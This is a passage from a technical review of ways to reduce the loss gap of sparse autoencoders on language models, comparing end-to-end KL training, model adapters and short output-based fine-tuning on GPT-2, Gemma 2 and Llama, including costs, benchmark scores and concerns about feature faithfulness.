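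The standard SAE reconstructed the same component accurately everywhere, because squared error rewarded this precision even though it hardly affected the model's predictions. In a map of the two dictionaries, one region held 593 latents from the standard SAE and only two from the other SAE. The directions of those 593 latents pointed partly away from the component.

Standard SAEs also seem to split features more finely. At layer 6, the average similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary was 0.166 higher in the standard SAE than in the KL-only SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the SAE trained with the later-layer term. In one group of latents for "by" and "from", the standard SAE's latents distinguished phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Directed by", while the latents from the SAE trained with the later-layer term responded to the words in many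 different contexts. Such distinctions may help reconstruct the activation without much affecting the next prediction, although a researcher might still want to know about them.

Braun and colleagues also scored about 200 latents from each SAE for automated interpretability, but compared standard SAEs only with the later-layer variant. At similar L0, the scores did not differ significantly at any of the three layers. At similar loss, the variant scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, but not significantly higher at layer 10. The SAEs with similar loss had very different L0, so the variant's advantage may come from using fewer latents rather than from better features at a given sparsity. Karvonen later found that end-to-end SAEs scored lower on several SAEBench tests, despite a similar loss.

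Lee and Heimersheim tested the features by moving activations along their decoder directions. If a direction matches something the model uses, this should change the predictions more than moving the activation in an arbitrary direction. They used latents that were not active in the passage, from SAEs with an L0 of about 30. Features from all three kinds of SAE had more effect than uniformly random directions, but the KL-only features had the least effect of the three. For small changes, standard features had more effect than those of the later-layer variant, though this difference shrank as the changes grew.

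Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite, and suggest that KL-only features are spread too evenly across directions, including many to which the model is insensitive. The result is evidence against the simple claim that end-to-end training finds the model's most important features. It doesn't show that standard features are the right ones, because a model can be sensitive to a direction without using it as a separate feature. They also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance with the same number of latents.

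### KL training on an 8-billion-parameter model

A later comparison on a larger model raises similar doubts. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and a language model that uses the list to predict text or answer questions about the original model. Their encoder stopped becoming more interpretable beyond a certain amount of training data. To find out why, they trained several baseline SAEs on the same data.

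All the baselines took activations from layer 15 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used TopK with K = 16 or 50. Each training passage had three consecutive 16-token segments, and the SAE reconstructed the activations in the middle one. One baseline minimized squared error. Another minimized the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' predictions in the middle segment, and a third minimized it in the last segment. Neither KL baseline had a loss term for later-layer activations.

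Huang and colleagues evaluated the encoders by averaging automated interpretability scores over 400 latents and by measuring how accurately the best single latent could identify user attributes such as marital status. They plotted the scores without giving exact values. The KL baselines' interpretability scores leveled off at around 72 million training tokens, and their accuracy on user attributes fell as the data increased. Raising K from 16 to 50 helped the squared-error SAEs substantially but helped the KL baselines less.

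Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL objective may be too easy. Once a few latents carry enough information for the next predictions, representing anything else does little to reduce the loss. This would be consistent with the low L0 that Braun and colleagues needed, but Huang and colleagues did not test it directly. The two studies' interpretability results do not conflict, since Braun and colleagues scored only the variant with later-layer terms. The Llama experiments also used at most 144 million tokens, about a third as many as the GPT-2 experiments, and user attributes are only one kind of concept that an SAE might capture.

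### The cost of end-to-end training

The main practical objection to the method is its cost. Karvonen identifies several reasons for it:

- Each training step requires a forward pass through the original model, another through the spliced model, and a backward pass to bring the gradient to the SAE. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to four.
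- The model has to run all the way to its output. A standard SAE needs only the layers up to its own, so engineers can stop the forward pass there.
- SAEs cannot share one set of stored activations, because the spliced pass depends on the current reconstruction from one particular SAE.
- Engineers cannot shuffle the activations. Attention in the later layers needs the tokens of a passage together and in order, so each batch contains many related activations. Shuffling generally improves SAEs, so this may reduce quality as well as efficiency.

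Karvonen gives the example of training six SAEs at the middle layer of a model. The extra passes multiply the computation by 4, running all the layers instead of half multiplies it by 2, and the lack of sharing multiplies it by 6:

4 × 2 × 6 = 48

Standard training runs half a forward pass for all six SAEs together, while end-to-end training runs the equivalent of four full passes for each one, or 24 in total, which is 48 times as much. This is an upper estimate, because the layers before the SAE are the same in both models. A careful implementation could start the second forward pass where the SAE is inserted and end the backward pass there. Each SAE would then need the equivalent of 2.5 forward passes, and the factor would fall to 30.

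These factors apply only to running the language model, not to the computation inside the SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, the encoder and decoder together had about 71 million weights, more than half as many as the language model, so the overall slowdown was much smaller. At layer 2, training took 3 hours 45 minutes for a standard SAE and 12 hours 24 minutes for a KL-only one. At layer 10, where fewer layers remain after the splice, the standard SAE took 5 hours 19 minutes and the KL-only one took 10 hours 12 minutes. The later-layer term added at most eight minutes, because training already computes the activations that the term compares.

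Braun and colleagues suggested that starting from a standard SAE might shorten the compute-heavy stage of training, because the later-layer variant learned many features similar to those of a standard SAE. In the forum discussion, Apollo Research expected mixing the two kinds of training to save a lot of compute, but had not made this a focus of the study.

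## Adapting the language model to a frozen dictionary

A researcher can leave a trained SAE unchanged and adapt the language model instead. Chen and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) added small adapters to the language model so that it would predict better from the reconstructions of SAEs trained in the ordinary way. On Google's Gemma 2 models, this closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap. The adapters needed 15 million tokens of training, less than a hundredth of the 2 billion used to train an SAE for the smallest of these models. But the repaired system no longer contains the exact model that the researcher set out to study.

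In *SAE Regularization Produces More Interpretable Models*, Lai and Heimersheim (2024) trained a four-layer toy model together with its SAEs. This lowered the loss gap in most layers but required training the language model from scratch.

### Training the adapters

Take the SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B again. Chen and colleagues freeze the SAE and all of the model's original weights. They then choose which layers to adapt and add an adapter to each weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks of those layers. Each training step has four parts:

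1. Run the original model on a passage, without the SAE or the adapters, and record its next-token probabilities y.
2. Run the model on the same passage with the SAE spliced in and the adapters switched on, and record the probabilities ŷ.
3. Compute the KL divergence between ŷ and y.
4. Pass the gradient back through the model and update the adapters.

It matters that y comes from the original model. If y came from the adapted model without the SAE, the adapters could reduce the divergence by making the later layers less sensitive to their input. The predictions with and without the SAE would then agree, but both could be bad. The method section of the paper describes the objective as the divergence between predictions "with and without the SAE inserted", which could refer to either model, but the introduction and the discussion of limitations identify the original model as the reference.

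An adapter after the SAE can change how later layers respond to the reconstruction, but it cannot restore missing information, because it receives only the reconstruction. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer fires when its input exceeds 1.15. On tokens of a certain kind, the original activation gives it an input of 1.2 in two thirds of cases and 0.9 in the rest, and the SAE has no latent for the feature that distinguishes them. The reconstruction with the lowest squared error gives the neuron the average input, 1.1, every time. The neuron then never fires, which is wrong in two thirds of cases. An adapter that strengthens the input by a tenth raises it to 1.21, so the neuron always fires and is wrong in only one third of cases.

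This made-up example shows why adapters can help even when the SAE's squared error is as low as it can be. It also shows that the same correction can make results worse on tokens where the neuron should have been inactive.

Training the adapters takes about as much computation per token as end-to-end training, but it uses far fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that their method is about ten million times faster than training a model and its SAEs together. They divide the 6 trillion tokens of Gemma-2-2B's pretraining by their own 15 million, which gives 400,000, and then divide by 0.03 because the adapters have at most 3 percent as many parameters as the model. The second division overstates the speedup, because training an adapter still requires a forward pass through the whole model and a backward pass through its frozen layers, so the time per token doesn't fall in proportion to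 the number of trainable parameters. A factor of 400,000 is closer to the real speedup.

### Why the type of SAE limits where adapters can go

Chen and colleagues can adapt every layer of the model if the SAE uses TopK. If it uses JumpReLU, they adapt only the layers after the SAE, because adapters in earlier layers could change the number of active latents.

Training adapters with a frozen JumpReLU SAE would tend to raise L0, because the KL objective has no sparsity penalty and extra active latents usually carry extra information about the activation. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.9 on some token, so it is off. An adapter in layer 5 can change the activation that reaches layer 12 and raise the input to 1.1, which turns the latent on. If L0 rises, part of the fall in loss would come from the extra active latents, and a comparison with the unrepaired SAE would be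 unfair. A TopK SAE always keeps K latents, so its L0 stays fixed even when the earlier layers change.

The position of the adapters also determines whether the code changes. If they all come after the SAE, the layers before it compute the same thing as in the original model, so the SAE receives the same activation and produces the same code on every token. If some adapters come before the SAE, it receives a different activation, and different latents may become active, although the number of active latents stays the same.

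Chen and colleagues used adapters only after the SAE in their experiments on Gemma Scope, whose SAEs use JumpReLU. This left the codes unchanged, so these results provide no evidence about how adaptation changes them. For the timing comparison and SAEBench, they trained their own TopK SAEs and adapted all layers.

### The share of the gap closed on Gemma Scope

Chen and colleagues trained adapters on 15 million random tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and measured the loss on another million. They tried adapter ranks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The adapters closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap, depending on the setting, and the remaining gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 nats.

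A repair in this range would reduce the 0.11-nat gap of the SAE in the earlier Neuronpedia example to between 0.05 and 0.08 nats. That is a useful gain from so little training, but it leaves roughly half of the gap or more.

Higher ranks reliably gave a lower loss. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so Chen and colleagues think more tokens would close more of the gap. Since the adapters are trained to match the original model's predictions, training does little to fit them to the text of the Pile itself. They could still have adjusted to the SAE's errors on this kind of text, and an evaluation on text from the same source would not reveal that.

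To see what influences the gain, Chen and colleagues varied one property of the SAE at a time on Gemma-2-2B:

- They changed L0 while keeping the SAE at layer 12 with about 16,000 latents. The adapters closed the largest share for the sparsest SAEs, but the gain remained substantial for denser ones.
- They changed the number of latents at layer 12 while keeping L0 at 68. Narrow SAEs gained most, although the effect was small.
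- They moved the SAE between layers 6 and 18, with L0 at 68 and about 16,000 latents. The share peaked at layer 9 but differed little overall.

They also compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using SAEs with an L0 close to 70. The adapters reduced the loss more in larger models, both in nats and as a share of the gap. This is encouraging because end-to-end training becomes especially slow for large models. But with only three model sizes, differences in the quality of the SAEs could also explain the trend.

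Chen and colleagues suggest that sparse SAEs, narrow SAEs and SAEs on large models may gain more because they start with larger gaps. That explains a larger gain in nats but doesn't fully explain a larger percentage gain, which already takes the initial gap into account. Poorer reconstructions would also have to contain a larger proportion of errors that adapters can correct. This is plausible for very sparse SAEs, which omit many features that the model could partly infer from the active latents and from other tokens, but the experiments do not test it.

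### Training time compared with end-to-end SAEs

For a direct comparison with end-to-end training, Chen and colleagues trained new TopK SAEs with K = 64 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. For each model, they trained one SAE to minimize squared error and another to minimize only the KL divergence of the outputs. Training used 2 billion tokens for Gemma and 4 billion for Llama.

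After each tenth of the squared-error training, they copied the unfinished SAE and trained rank-64 adapters around the copy, using 15 million tokens for Gemma and 100 million for Llama. The times in the table include the SAE's training up to that point. The gaps are the published losses minus the original models' losses of 2.476 and 2.548 nats.

| Model | Remaining loss gap (nats) | Squared-error SAE | Squared-error SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE | Published speedup over end-to-end |
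|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.124 | 59 hours | 12 hours | 37 hours | 3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.114 | not reached | 12 hours | 79 hours | 7 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.104 | not reached | 12 hours | 148 hours | 12 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.094 | not reached | 12 hours | 243 hours | 20 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.074 | not reached | 107 hours | not reached | none |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.182 | not reached | 9 hours | 96 hours | 10 times |
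| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.172 | not reached | 12 hours | 113 hours | 9 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.162 | not reached | 19 hours | 135 hours | 7 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.152 | not reached | 70 hours | 156 hours | 2 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.122 | not reached | not reached | 213 hours | none |

The 12-hour figure appears four times for Gemma, probably because it marks the first copy of the SAE to which Chen and colleagues adapted the model. With adapters, the gap was 0.094 nats even when the SAE had completed only a tenth of its training. Without adapters, the squared-error SAE never got below 0.114 nats during training. Training the SAE for 107 hours and then adapting the model reduced the gap to 0.074 nats, so the adapters closed a little more than a third of the finished SAE's gap. This agrees with the results on Gemma Scope.

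The 20-fold speedup depends heavily on the chosen target. Near that target, the end-to-end SAE's loss was falling very slowly, and the last 0.01 nats took 95 hours. At a gap of 0.124 nats, the speedup was only threefold. The baseline could probably also have been faster, because Chen and colleagues used the learning rates that Gao and colleagues recommended for TopK SAEs and did not tune them for end-to-end training. That training had apparently not converged when they stopped it after more than a week.

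On Llama, the end-to-end SAE eventually overtook the adapted model, reaching a loss gap of 0.122 nats, about a fifth smaller than the adapted model's lowest gap of about 0.152 nats. One possible reason is that the Llama SAE had twice as many tokens of end-to-end training as the Gemma SAE. Adapters reach a moderate loss gap faster, but training an SAE end-to-end for more than 150 hours may produce a smaller one.

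The number of backward passes through the language model is a simpler comparison, because it doesn't depend on the hardware or on a target loss. End-to-end training on Gemma needed a backward pass for all 2 billion tokens, about 130 times as many as the adapters' 15 million. On Llama, the ratio was 40. Chen and colleagues suggest that adapting the model is faster because it offers many more ways to reduce the loss than changing an SAE at one layer. But adapters in only the layer directly after the SAE achieved most of the gain, so the correction may be fairly simple.

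The comparison also leaves out a competing repair by Karvonen, who used end-to-end training only for a short final fine-tune of an SAE already trained on squared error. Like the adapters, this fine-tune has the advantage of starting from a trained dictionary, whereas an end-to-end SAE learns its dictionary from scratch.

### Tests of the latents

Chen and colleagues ran most of SAEBench on the TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, once with the original model and once with rank-64 adapters in all layers. They used the same SAE weights both times. The last column gives noise thresholds that Chanin calculated for a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide here.

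| Test | Original model | Adapted model | Difference | Smallest reliable difference, from Chanin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, best score | 0.448 | 0.526 | +0.078 | 0.031 with 10 latents; 0.086 with 500 |
| SCR, average | 0.289 | 0.314 | +0.025 | not given |
| TPP, best score | 0.372 | 0.412 | +0.040 | 0.083 with 50 latents; 0.039 with 500 |
| TPP, average | 0.111 | 0.145 | +0.034 | not given |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | +0.028 | 0.035 |
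| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 | +0.005 | not audited |

These results only weakly support Chen and colleagues' description of them as a meaningful improvement on most of the tests. The gain in sparse probing is within the noise that Chanin measured, and the gain in TPP is within it or at its edge. The automated interpretability and absorption scores hardly changed.

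The gain in SCR, the test that removes a false cue from a classifier, comes almost entirely from one setting. When the test zeroed 100 latents, the score was 0.526 with the adapted model and 0.400 with the original. With other numbers of latents, the two models scored almost the same. The 0.126 difference exceeds the noise thresholds at both 10 and 500 latents, so the random seed probably doesn't explain all of it. But if the adapters had made the latents better at separating concepts in general, scores at neighboring settings should also have risen. Chanin also found that SCR can give worse SAEs higher scores when it zeroes many latents, which is another reason to treat the gain with caution.

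These scores could change only because some of the adapters came before the SAE. Sparse probing, for example, trains a classifier on the codes, and automated interpretability depends on which passages activate a latent. Adapters after the SAE don't change the codes, so they affect neither test. The repaired Gemma Scope SAEs must therefore score the same on both tests as before the repair, apart from randomness in the evaluation. Their repair improves the language model's predictions without making the latents easier or harder to interpret.

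Chen and colleagues point out that the SAEBench tests they used do not measure how latents affect the next token. They therefore added a test of steering, which means changing a model's behavior by strengthening or weakening a direction in its activations. If v is the decoder direction of a latent, with length 1, they replace the activation x with

x + α(x · v)v

The product x · v is the strength of the activation along v, so α = 1 doubles this component and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

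Chen and colleagues chose four latents, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. For each latent, a language model wrote texts on which it fires, and steering should make these texts more probable. A second collection contained Arabic tweets, medical facts, recipes, quotations from Shakespeare and legal texts. Steering should leave the probability of these texts unchanged or lower it. They tuned α on the medical facts, separately for the original and adapted models, and evaluated it on the other unrelated texts. They rescaled the log-likelihoods so that the values before steering run from 0 to 100.

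For all four latents, steering raised the likelihood of the relevant texts more in the adapted model. The extra gain was 2.50 points for Donald Trump, 0.97 for San Francisco, 0.86 for machine learning and 0.44 for Covid-19. All four 90 percent confidence intervals exclude zero, though the one for machine learning by only 0.04 points. On unrelated texts, the adapted model did better by 0.84 points for machine learning, and the other three differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

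The effect is consistent but small, and four latents about prominent topics are not a representative sample of the dictionary's 18,432. The effect is also expected, because the adapted layers were trained on activations built entirely from decoder directions and could learn to respond more strongly to them. A stronger response makes the latents more useful for controlling the adapted model, but it is not evidence that the original model used the same directions in the same way.

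### Later layers and individual tokens

In GPT-2, training SAEs only on KL divergence moved the activations in later layers away from the original ones. To check whether their repair does the same, Chen and colleagues compared the original model's activations on 500,000 tokens with those of the spliced model, with and without the adapters. At the layers after the SAE, the adapters brought the activations slightly closer to the original ones, as measured by both distance and cosine similarity.

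The improvement in later-layer activations is small, but it is more meaningful because training did not target it directly. The loss measured only the divergence of the outputs, so the adapters could have improved predictions without bringing later-layer activations closer to the originals. They likely did not because the dictionary was frozen. An SAE trained on squared error, unlike one trained only on KL divergence, gives the later layers an input close to the original activation, and low-rank adapters trained briefly can't move the later activations very far from where they start.

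The adapters lower the spliced model's average loss, but Chen and colleagues found that they raise its loss on 37 percent of tokens. Most of the overall improvement came from modest decreases of about 0.01 to 1 nat on many tokens, rather than from a few tokens on which the SAE had failed badly.

Some of the tokens that became worse probably reflect real harm, as in the example of the neuron that now always fires. Others may not, because the adapters are trained to match the original model's prediction rather than the text. Suppose the original model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.40, the spliced model gives it 0.50, and the adapters bring this down to 0.42. The loss on this token rises by ln(0.50/0.42), or 0.17 nats, even though the probability is now much closer to the original. Measuring the KL divergence on each token would distinguish such cases from real harm. The 37 percent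 is therefore not the share of tokens on which the repair moved the model away from its target, but it does show that an average improvement does not guarantee an improvement on any particular passage, which matters to a researcher explaining one specific output.

### Knowledge and common sense

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. They tested each model with and without the SAE, and with and without the adapters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

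| Model size and test | With SAE, original | With SAE, adapted | Without SAE, original | Without SAE, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, MMLU | 44.2 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| 2B, HellaSwag | 50.9 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| 9B, MMLU | 64.2 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| 9B, HellaSwag | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| 27B, MMLU | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| 27B, HellaSwag | 61.0 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

With the SAE spliced in, the adapters raised all six scores. They recovered between 26 and 45 percent of the accuracy lost to the SAE, similar to or a little below the share of the loss gap that they closed on the Pile. If the two scores in a comparison were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.7 on HellaSwag. The gains on MMLU for the 2B and 9B models and on HellaSwag for the 27B model are more than twice that standard error. The other three gains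 would be unconvincing alone, but a real improvement is likely because all six scores rose. The gains also suggest that the adapters did not merely adjust to the text of the Pile.

Without the SAE, five of the six scores rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points, but none of these gains reaches twice its standard error. The sixth score, MMLU for the 9B model, fell by 1.2 points, which is at least twice its standard error. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adapters do not harm the model's general abilities. The adapters evidently did no great damage, but the results do not establish that they are harmless or that they improve the model.

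Chen and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its standard errors of about 1.6 points are too large to detect changes of this size. In the spliced 27B model, three of the four scores on this test fell after adaptation, by up to 2.7 points, but even the largest drop could be due to chance.

### Which model the latents now describe

The main objection, which Chen and colleagues raise themselves, is that their method changes the model, while mechanistic interpretability usually studies a frozen one. This may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that the adapters bring the predictions closer to those of the original model. A researcher who is going to splice in an SAE anyway therefore gets a more faithful system by using the adapters.

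The reply holds for predictions and, by a small margin, for activations in the later layers. An unadapted model running on reconstructions also makes errors that the original model does not, so a researcher who studies its behavior is partly studying those errors. But the reply doesn't extend to feature faithfulness, and what goes wrong depends on where the adapters are placed.

When all the adapters come after the SAE, explanations of when a latent fires stay valid, as they do when a repair only rescales the latents. But later layers respond to the latent differently. In the example of the neuron, the adapter strengthened the input by a tenth, so zeroing a latent that used to contribute 1.0 to this input now removes 1.1. An experiment that zeroes latents therefore measures their effects in the adapted model, which may differ from their effects in the original.

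Adapting the model can also suggest a false explanation, which is a more serious error than a wrong size. In that example, a feature missing from the dictionary decides whether the neuron fires in the original model, but in the adapted model the latents alone make it fire every time. The adapted model therefore agrees with the original more often, but it makes the missing feature seem to have no role. Without the adapters, the neuron would often fail to fire, which would widen the loss gap and indicate that the dictionary was incomplete. Adapting the model can hide this sign without adding anything to the dictionary.

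Adapters before the SAE create a further problem because they alter the activations it encodes. A latent that fired on mentions of San Francisco may also begin to fire on something else if that helps carry useful information through the SAE. The almost unchanged automated interpretability score does not rule this out, because the test generates a new description of each latent from its current activations. A latent that changed its meaning but remained easy to describe would score just as well. A more direct check would be to run the original and adapted models on the same passages and count how often the same latents are active. Descriptions written for the original model would still apply only where the active latents match.

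The tests without the SAE raise a similar difficulty. A higher MMLU score is welcome if the goal is a more capable model, but for a researcher who wants to understand the original model, it is as much a departure as an equal drop. The training objective doesn't prevent such departures, because it compares the adapted model with the original only while the SAE is in place. If the researcher removes the SAE, the adapters still correct for errors that it no longer introduces.

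A researcher can avoid the loss gap without changing any weights by adding the SAE's error back to the reconstruction. Since x̂ + (x − x̂) = x, the model then predicts exactly as it did originally. Researchers have used these error terms to find circuits, the chains of features through which a model produces a particular behavior. Chen and colleagues note that this makes the circuits less interpretable, because part of the computation runs through a vector that no latent explains. Adapters remove the error vector, but the changed weights then compensate for some of what it contained. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested whether circuits found in an adapted model are more faithful to the original model's behavior.

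The objection is much weaker if people use the spliced and adapted model itself. Its later layers compute everything from the latents, so an explanation in terms of latents describes the system that produced the output. The original model then serves only as a standard for how well the adapted one should perform. The adapted 9B model's MMLU accuracy is still about 4 percentage points below the original's.

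## Fine-tuning the dictionary on the model's outputs

In March 2025 Karvonen tested a mix of ordinary and end-to-end training that Apollo Research had expected to save compute. He trained SAEs on squared error, then switched for the last 25 million tokens to a loss that also includes the model's outputs. He puts a typical training run at 250 million to 5 billion tokens, so this final stage is 0.5 to 10 percent of one. It closed 20 to 50 percent of the loss gap. Fine-tuning the SAE this way leaves the language model unchanged, which avoids the main objection to adapters. But it changes the dictionary, and the effect on the features depends on the type of SAE.

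### Balancing two losses of different size

Each step of the final stage works as in end-to-end training and updates the SAE's encoder and decoder. The loss is

½ (MSE + α KL)

MSE here is the squared error at the SAE's own layer, which the later-layer variant of Braun and colleagues leaves out.

The factor α is necessary because the two losses differ greatly in size. Karvonen found that the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether he had normalized the activations. A fixed weight that suits one SAE could therefore be far too large or too small for another. He recomputes it for every batch:

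α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. If a batch has a squared error of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.01, then α is 200, α KL is 2.0, and the total is ½ (2.0 + 2.0) = 2.0, the same as the squared error alone. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead uses a fixed weight of 0.1 on the KL divergence and trains only the decoder.

Training has to treat α as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the KL divergence in α's denominator would cancel the KL divergence that α multiplies, and the fine-tune would train only on squared error. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) states this condition for its version of the loss. Karvonen's equations leave it implicit, but his results suggest that he met it, because the combined loss lowered the model's loss as much as training on KL divergence alone.

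With α held constant, the gradient of the loss is

½ MSE (∇MSE / MSE + ∇KL / KL)

Each term in the brackets is a relative change, so lowering the KL divergence by 1 percent is worth as much as lowering the squared error by 1 percent. Suppose an update in the example raises the squared error from 2.0 to 2.02 and lowers the KL divergence from 0.01 to 0.009. With α still at 200, the loss falls from 2.0 to ½ (2.02 + 1.8) = 1.91, so training favors this update. But if the next batch has the same errors, α rises to about 224 and the loss is 2.02. An engineer who watches only the loss would think that training had made things worse. The loss with the updated α always equals the squared error, so the KL divergence needs a separate plot.

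### Keeping the learning rate and the sparsity

The balance is meant to let engineers keep settings they have already tuned. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the most delicate setting is the penalty's weight. If the penalty contributes 0.4 to the loss in the example, the reconstruction term during ordinary training is 2.0, five times as large. If the raw KL divergence of 0.01 replaced the squared error, the penalty would be 40 times as large as the reconstruction term, and training would turn off many latents that the reconstruction needs. With α, the reconstruction part stays at 2.0, still five times the penalty.

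The learning rate carries over for a similar reason. In plain gradient descent, a loss 200 times smaller makes the steps 200 times smaller. Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the loss, so with Adam the balance matters mainly for the ratio between the reconstruction term and the penalties.

Two losses with equal values can still have different gradients. In the earlier example with two directions, the outputs were 100 times as sensitive to the first as to the second, and the error was (0.1, 1). The squared error is 1.01, and its gradient with respect to the error is (0.2, 2). The KL divergence is about 1.00, so α is about 1.01 and the gradient of α KL is about (10.1, 1.01). The two losses contribute the same amount to the total, but the gradient from the KL term is five times as long and points mostly in the sensitive direction. The gradient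 opposing the sparsity penalty may therefore be larger than it was before the switch, even though the ratio of the losses has not changed.

L0 did drift somewhat when Karvonen fine-tuned ReLU SAEs. He suggests that unshuffled activations may be the reason, but unequal gradients could have the same effect. To correct the drift, he uses a simple controller adapted from code by Glen Taggart. After each step, it multiplies the penalty's weight by 0.999 if L0 is below the target and by 1.001 otherwise. About 700 steps in the same direction halve or double the weight. A fine-tune on 15 million tokens with 2,048 tokens per batch has more than 7,000 steps, which is enough for the controller to correct even a large drift.

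TopK SAEs need no controller. For ReLU SAEs, the controller makes the comparison before and after the repair fair and allows training to update the encoder. Wright and Sharkey, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, had to freeze the encoder once they removed the sparsity penalty. Karvonen keeps the penalty throughout, but multiplies each latent's value in it by the length of the latent's decoder column, which serves the same purpose as fixing the column lengths.

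### The gap closed and the time saved

For the main comparison, Karvonen trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. The two-stage SAEs used squared error for the first 475 million and the combined loss for the last 25 million. The end-to-end SAEs used the combined loss from the start. He trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents and K = 20, 40, 80 and 160 on Gemma-2-2B, and one pair with about 16,000 latents and K = 80 on the much smaller Pythia-160M. He trained all SAEs for the same model on the same passages in the same order.

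The two-stage SAEs matched or beat the end-to-end SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at K = 40, 80 and 160, and did slightly better on Pythia-160M. On both models, they took about half as long to train. The repair closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap, similar to the 30 to 55 percent that Chen and colleagues reported for adapters on other SAEs.

The two-stage run saves a larger share of language model computation than of time, because both runs also have to train the SAE itself, which takes about as long in either case. If a forward pass on a million tokens is one unit, end-to-end training takes 4 × 500 = 2,000 units and the two-stage run takes 475 + 4 × 25 = 575 units, or 29 percent as many. Karvonen ran the whole language model during the squared-error stage, but he could have stopped at the SAE's layer and halved the computation needed to collect activations.

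The advantage grows when an engineer trains several SAEs together. For six SAEs at the middle layer, one set of activations requires about 238 units and the six final stages require 600, for a total of 838. Training all six end-to-end takes 12,000 units by the same count, so the two-stage method needs 7 percent as much. This agrees with Karvonen's estimate that the time saved can easily exceed 90 percent in such cases.

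At K = 20, the two-stage SAE did worse than the end-to-end one and had not converged when training stopped. Very sparse SAEs leave out more of each activation, so the final stage probably has more to correct, and 25 million tokens may not be enough. Karvonen suggests using more tokens or a different learning rate.

At K = 160, training on squared error alone gave a loss similar to or slightly better than the end-to-end SAE's, and the short final stage lowered that loss further. Karvonen suspects that squared error is an easier objective and is sufficient when many latents are active. He also notes that the shared order of passages prevented shuffling, which may have affected the training.

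This seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues, whose end-to-end SAEs had less than half the loss gap of standard SAEs at L0 between 50 and 300. The reason may be that their SAEs could lower an L1 penalty by making the reconstructions much shorter. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and the squared error in Karvonen's loss also penalizes short reconstructions. The 500 million training tokens may also have been too few. The end-to-end TopK SAE that Chen and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B eventually overtook its squared-error counterpart, but in a training run four times as long.

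Karvonen's paper is also inconsistent about the learning rate. The main text describes a rate that starts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and falls linearly to zero during the final stage, and calls this decay important for the best results. The appendix gives a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the comparison with end-to-end training and the linear decay for the other experiments. Lowering the rate at the end of training usually reduces the loss whatever the objective, so if only the two-stage SAEs had the decay, part of their advantage over end-to-end training came from it. If none of the SAEs in the comparison had it, the results may understate what both methods can achieve.

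A control that continued with squared error for the last 25 million tokens, on the same learning rate schedule, would show how much of the improvement comes from training on the model's outputs. The extra tokens alone probably don't explain the improvement, since continued training had almost no effect in Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*.

### Leaving out the squared error

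Karvonen also fine-tuned one SAE on KL divergence alone. This SAE came from the SAEBench suite and had K = 80 and about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The paper's main text describes the combined loss, KL divergence plus squared error, as more effective, but the appendix reports virtually no difference in validation loss between the two versions. The squared reconstruction error on the training data was much worse with KL divergence alone.

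The squared error therefore seems not to improve the predictions, but it keeps the reconstruction close to the original activation. Braun and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained from scratch reached similar outputs through very different activations. Karvonen's result shows that this problem also arises when training starts from a good dictionary and lasts only 25 million tokens. This is a reason to prefer the combined loss, because the prediction loss alone would not show that the reconstructions had moved away from the original activations.

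A low squared error at the SAE's layer is only indirect evidence of path faithfulness. Fine-tuning may leave the size of the error almost unchanged but shift it toward directions that affect the output less. Activations in later layers would then probably move closer to the original ones, but Karvonen did not measure them. Both Braun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured these activations for their own methods, and the same measurement would be easy to make here.

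### Mixed results on SAEBench

To see how the repair affects the features, Karvonen fine-tuned ReLU and TopK SAEs that he and colleagues had trained for SAEBench. Those SAEs had been trained on shuffled activations, as is usual. They had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and he fine-tuned them for 15 million tokens. In a separate test, he scored the SAEs from his comparison of fine-tuning with end-to-end training.

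The table gives the direction of the changes he singles out. A dash means he does not single out a change for that test.

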